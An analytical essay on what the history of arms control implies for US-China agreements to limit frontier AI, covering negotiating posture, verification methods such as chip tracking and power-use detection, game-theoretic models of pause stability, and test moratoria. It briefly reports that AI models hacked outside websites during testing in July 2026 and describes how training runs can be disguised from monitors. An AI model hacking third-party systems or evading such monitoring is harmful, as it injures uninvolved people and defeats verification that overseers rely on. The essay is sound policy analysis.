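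Some campaigners in Geneva now want to leave the CCW and start a separate process, as Norway did for cluster munitions. Governments that build the technology while calling for limits on it would then have to decide whether to take part. In the CCW, France and Germany could support a treaty knowing that Russia would block it, and China could support a ban on use without being asked about its laboratories.

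## What do the past cases imply for agreements to limit frontier AI?

People on every side of the debate over AI can cite the history of arms control. Some want a state to build up a lead and negotiate from it, while others want the leading state to restrain itself first. Sceptics regard a rival's call for limits as a competitive tactic. Many scholars think these questions of strategy and motive matter less than how useful the weapon is and whether anyone can verify compliance with a ban.

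### Negotiating from a lead

In June 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The argument for getting ahead before negotiating is that a rival that expects to win has no reason to sign an agreement. The best precedent for this argument is the Washington conference of 1921, where Britain and Japan accepted limits on warships while facing an American programme they could hardly match.

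A lead also gives a state time to react if the other side cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of the race, assumes a follower that is six months behind and makes most of its progress by picking up the leader's methods. The follower learns less as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These numbers are illustrative and do not measure the real gap between the United States and China.

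The argument's weakness is that a leader has little reason to stop. The United States was ahead on missiles with several warheads, tested them during the talks of the 1970s, then worried for a decade about the Soviet copies. On 8 September 2026 Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A government that would refuse to stop whether ahead or behind never reaches the point where its lead is supposed to help.

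### Restraint first

Advocates of restraint reply that somebody has to stop first and that the leader is in the best position to do so. They can cite Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons, which helped make possible a treaty with the same rules for everyone. For AI, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends a step that would give up little. It wants the United States and China to publish their research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and on keeping control of models. It thinks American publication might be worthwhile even if China published nothing, because Chinese companies could build the methods into models that anyone can download.

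Halting development would be a greater sacrifice. In Gan's example, the leader can stop alone for 12 months before the follower catches up. He puts the chance of a catastrophe at 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if only the leader pauses for a year, and 27 per cent if both do. On these figures, a pause by the leader alone would reduce the risk almost as much as a joint pause. But the figures assume that the danger ends for both countries once either has AI that outperforms top experts in every field, perhaps because the winner can then protect everyone. Without that assumption, the risk is 79 per cent even with a joint pause of two years.

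The historical record is also less encouraging than the Nixon example suggests. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the American one ended, and Russia and China enlarged their nuclear forces while the United States held its numbers steady.

### Limits as a way to catch up or stay ahead

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would want an AI treaty because it intends to cheat, knowing that courts would hold American companies to the rules. They add that China is behind in the best models and the chips to run them, so slowing everyone down would help it. They compare the expected cheating with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They want Washington to deny China and its allies chips,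 manufacturing tools and software rather than negotiate.

Beijing similarly complains that American export controls are an attempt to hold back China's development. In late August 2026, Chinese state television published two conditions for talks. The two sides would have to distinguish genuine security threats from "merely technological competition", and the United States would have to prove that any rules bound its own companies.

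Both accusations may be true. In 1971 the Pentagon wanted four missile defence bases for every Soviet one, and in 1983 Moscow offered to scrap its satellite interceptor just as its lead was disappearing. But a self-interested proposal can still be worth accepting if its terms are fair. China's proposals would not slow development, so Dodge and Hochberg's argument about slowing the leader fits them poorly.

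Their argument about cheating is stronger, and the Soviet germ programme supports it better than Versailles does. They acknowledge that the victors of the First World War knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to act. Better inspection would not have solved that problem.

The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met the second Chinese condition. In 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks and had OpenAI limit the release of another, but it did not restrict Chinese downloadable models. However, the administration has kept the rules for such decisions secret, so China can judge only by the results.

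### Looking at the weapon instead of the posture

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, Scharre and Lamberth compared attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity onwards. They grouped the factors that affect success into desirability and feasibility. The desirability of a limit depends on the weapon's military value weighed against how horrible or destabilising it seems. Feasibility depends on whether the limit is clear, whether armies can comply in practice, whether others can verify compliance, and how many countries have to agree.

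They rank military value as the most important influence on whether states want limits. Their list of influences doesn't include whether the state proposing a limit also builds the weapon. Two cases support their ranking: the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons but keep chemical ones, and Britain's decision to give up its M85 cluster munitions.

Scharre and Lamberth also found that simple bans tend to last longer than rules about when an army may use a weapon. A ban on gas is clear, but a ban on AI would be like a promise in the 1890s not to industrialise. They therefore recommend looking for limits on particular military uses of AI. The November 2024 understanding that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons is one such limit. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests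 building on it with official talks about other military uses.

Later work differs on how early to set limits. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, want governments, weapons experts and AI companies to agree on restraint before armies depend on AI. Scharre and Lamberth agree that giving up a weapon is easier before an army has it, but warn that early rules often misjudge how a technology will develop. For example, in 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but in 1915 Germany released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth think early bans work better when they target a weapon's purpose, as the ban on lasers designed to blind people does.

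Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues recommend an Oslo-style treaty on autonomous weapons.

An agreement without formal oversight can still be easy to check. The naval treaty of 1922 had no inspection clause, and Scharre and Lamberth suggest that its parties may have assumed they could see one another's battleships anyway. For many AI systems, governments would have no inspectors and could not check compliance by sight, because a missile with new software looks the same as one without it.

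### Where the comparison with earlier weapons fails

AI is valuable in war, commerce and science, unlike the germ weapons that Nixon gave up. His example is therefore weaker evidence that states can restrain themselves on AI before reaching an international agreement.

The future value of the most advanced AI is still in dispute. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, considers whether AI with general abilities would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. The leading states have a great deal to lose by stopping if it would overturn the balance, but if it would mainly spread destructive power, they have a shared reason to keep it from others, as the nuclear powers did in 1968.

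Warships and missiles can be counted and scrapped. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts that even when a banned Soviet missile looked identical to a permitted one, inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. A trained AI model consists of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and a government could delete them in front of inspectors but keep a copy. This weakens the lesson that a state should build something in order to trade it away, since the other side could not be sure the state had given anything up.

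Chips and data centres are physical, however, so a government could trade them. The United States could also offer to relax its chip export controls, the nearest equivalent to the unfinished battleships of 1921. It has shown little interest in this. It kept the controls out of its offer when it proposed an alert system for AI incidents in September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

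A training run leaves no debris for other countries to track, which makes the American pledge of 2022 not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests a weaker precedent for AI. But a long run may be hard to hide from someone who can measure a data centre's electricity use, which rises and falls in a regular rhythm because training repeats the same sequence of calculations many times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that picks up this rhythm. The best disguise its developers found escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, and it required 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

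A president can close an army's factory by directive, but he needs legal powers to stop the companies that build frontier AI. The lessons of 1969 and 1979 are therefore weaker for AI, because the governments making those promises owned the weapons. Companies can also build a technology while campaigning to restrict it. Anthropic, a leading developer, is urging its rivals to accept a form of AI arms control, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026). In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had hacked outside websites. They paused training on new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed training.

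Unlike in the past cases, only two countries lead in frontier AI. This makes an agreement easier, since limits work better when few states have to agree, as Scharre and Lamberth found.

### What inspectors could and could not detect

Most proposals for verifying AI limits start with chips, because large models need thousands of them and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could start counting them at once. Timing how quickly new chips answer signals from servers around the world might also show where they are.

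Knowing where chips are does not show what they are being used for. A data centre could keep records of its work, and inspectors could repeat samples of it on computers that both governments trust. The data centre could also connect its chips in small groups, with links between groups fast enough to run a finished model but too slow to train a large one. Foreign testers could also examine a model inside a secure part of a chip that runs only programs both sides have approved, which would give them the test results without showing them the weights.

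| Method | What it could detect or prevent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Chips that leave a declared data centre | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is used for |
| Chips that report their location | Chips moved to another country | Chips whose secret key someone has extracted |
| Measuring power use | Long training runs at a monitored site | Unmonitored sites and small experiments |
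| Repeating samples of recorded work | False records | Work on undeclared chips |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Large training runs | Research that needs few chips |
| Testing models in secure hardware | A substituted model | Abilities the tests fail to reveal |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects of any size | Projects run by loyal staff or by AI systems |

Most of these verification methods need years of development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes pilots now running on racks of chips, though Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification equipment and so has a commercial interest in the idea. Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses methods based on human oversight, mathematical proof and computing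 infrastructure, and notes that they vary in maturity.

Good monitoring equipment will not settle how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from the science of detecting explosions. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

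Daley thinks AI could make such disputes worse. Records of chip use that reassure a rival may also reveal how quickly the inspected country can mobilise its computers and where its weak points are. That country therefore restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the treaty then demand more intrusive inspections. He suggests designing equipment that reports only whether a rule has been kept, and having both countries test it before they negotiate.

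Inspectors would also have to work quickly. The most detailed proposal for a joint pause is Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In the plan, the two countries reach agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that would let both countries make their systems safe without fearing that the other was racing ahead.

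Gan models whether a pause like this could last. In his example, a pause is worth 2.5 to each country if both keep it, and a race is worth 1.0 to each. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time, and 1.0 if the other side catches it and restarts. If q is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which is less than 2.5 once q is above 0.32. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating by catching about one attempt in three. But a government that misjudged the odds and cheated anyway would still have about a two-thirds chance of success, so a country that feared the consequences would want better inspection.

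Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a follower that cheats could catch up faster. It would need 12 months at the start but only 5.7 months two years later, so inspectors would have to find the violation in less than half the time. Gan assumes that faster detection costs more, and with his numbers the cost exceeds the agreement's value after 18.9 months, far short of Plan A's five years. The pause could last 31.8 months if inspection cost half as much, but the agreement would not work even at the start if it cost twice as much.

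Gan also assumes that the two countries have equal influence over the future in a race or a joint pause. If the weaker one expects a quarter of the influence instead of half, his formulas give it a payoff of 1.6 from the pause, 0.4 from being caught cheating, and still 3.2 from cheating successfully. To deter it, inspectors would have to catch 57 per cent of its attempts to cheat instead of 32. An agreement that preserves a large lead is therefore harder to police, which is an argument against negotiating while far ahead.

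### A halt to one dangerous kind of development

A government could permanently stop one kind of AI work without waiting for others, as Nixon did with germ weapons in 1969. This would be hard with AI that designs its own successors, which may be the most dangerous kind of development but is also the one the leading companies most want. It would be easier to stop work such as training models to make viruses more dangerous. The leading powers would gain little from such models, but a weak state or a terrorist group might want them, as poorer countries might have wanted germ weapons in Nixon's time.

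The government would have to define the work clearly enough to avoid a dispute like the one over toxins. It would also have to say which defensive research could continue, because vaccine designers need some of the same knowledge. The halt would have to bind every company and agency, including the intelligence services, since the CIA kept a small stock of germ agents after Nixon's order.

Outsiders would struggle to check compliance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to verify a ban on a type of AI research. It cites an estimate that about half the new methods behind two leading models came from experiments on fewer than eight advanced chips. No known technique could reliably find every group of chips that small. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deals only with work that uses thousands of chips for months, so its methods would not help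 much either.

A credible halt would therefore depend mostly on monitoring researchers. Scher estimates that the people who can advance frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for a government to monitor. He suggests paying whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does, and stationing auditors inside companies, as the nuclear regulator has done at every American nuclear plant since 1978. He guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it by at least 90 per cent, but he calls that figure speculative. His methods may work less well as AI systems take over the research, because AI systems are easier to copy and hide than people.

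A government that stopped work on dangerous viruses would also need a fallback, as Nixon had with nuclear weapons. Good vaccines and early detection of outbreaks might provide one.

### A moratorium on tests

The American pledge of 2022 ruled out one harmful kind of test but did not restrict the weapons themselves. An equivalent for AI would be a promise not to test models' hacking abilities on systems connected to the internet. The incidents of July 2026 showed that such tests can harm people who are not involved in them. A company would give up little by making this promise, because it could still test its models on isolated computers.

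Victims would notice some breaches of the promise, but they might not be able to tell who was responsible, because an AI agent can attack through computers in other countries, while a missile has a visible launch site. The promise would be more credible if companies kept tamper-proof logs of their tests and let outside investigators read them after an incident. The two governments could report such incidents through the channel they agreed on in September 2026.

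A larger moratorium would cover training runs above a certain size. Daley considers a weaker rule requiring countries to declare such runs and let others monitor them. It would give each side warning without stopping either from building, which he thinks could appeal to rivals that expect to keep competing. Bessent has said that the United States and China will keep competing but should share testing methods and warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

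Any limit on the size of training runs would need regular revision, because better methods let a small run produce what once took a large one, and a finished model can become more capable by using more computing on each answer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that uses such limits, acknowledges that these advances could make it less effective.

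A country could avoid appearing to lock in its own lead by naming a start date in advance and applying the same limit to its next model. It should also make the moratorium short and renewable because, judging by Gan's model, a long one would probably become unstable. In that model, verified safety research by both countries extends the workable period from 18.9 to 25.5 months. Even so, most of the countries that join might have nothing to stop. When the United States announced a moratorium on destructive anti-satellite missile tests in 2022, none of the other three countries that had destroyed satellites joined.

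### Building unless there is a deal

A government could follow NATO's 1979 example and announce that it would start a very large training run on a certain date unless its rival accepted verified limits. For this to work, the rival would have to believe both that the run would go ahead without a deal and that a deal would stop it.

The United States could credibly threaten to keep building frontier AI without an agreement, because its companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Its promise to stop under an agreement would be harder to believe, because investors want the models whatever China does, just as NATO said it needed new missiles whatever Moscow did. The government has shown that it can block a model's release, but it would also need clear legal power to stop training and a plan for the companies' unused chips.

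NATO could still trade its missiles away after deploying them, but nobody can prove that a finished model has been scrapped, so an offer to give one up would lose most of its value when training ended. The approach would work better for data centres, which take time to build and are visible to satellites. A treaty could require their owners to leave them empty or open them to inspectors.

NATO was also trying to match missiles that the Soviet Union already had. The United States is ahead in AI, so in this respect it is closer to where it stood on multiple warheads, when building first gave Moscow a reason to copy it. China is nearer to NATO's position in 1979, and could announce a large expansion of computing power unless Washington agreed to common limits and relaxed its chip controls. If either country allowed four years for talks, as NATO did, the models would be very different by the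 end. The two countries would need to agree in advance on what inspectors would measure, so that their experts were not still arguing about it at the deadline.
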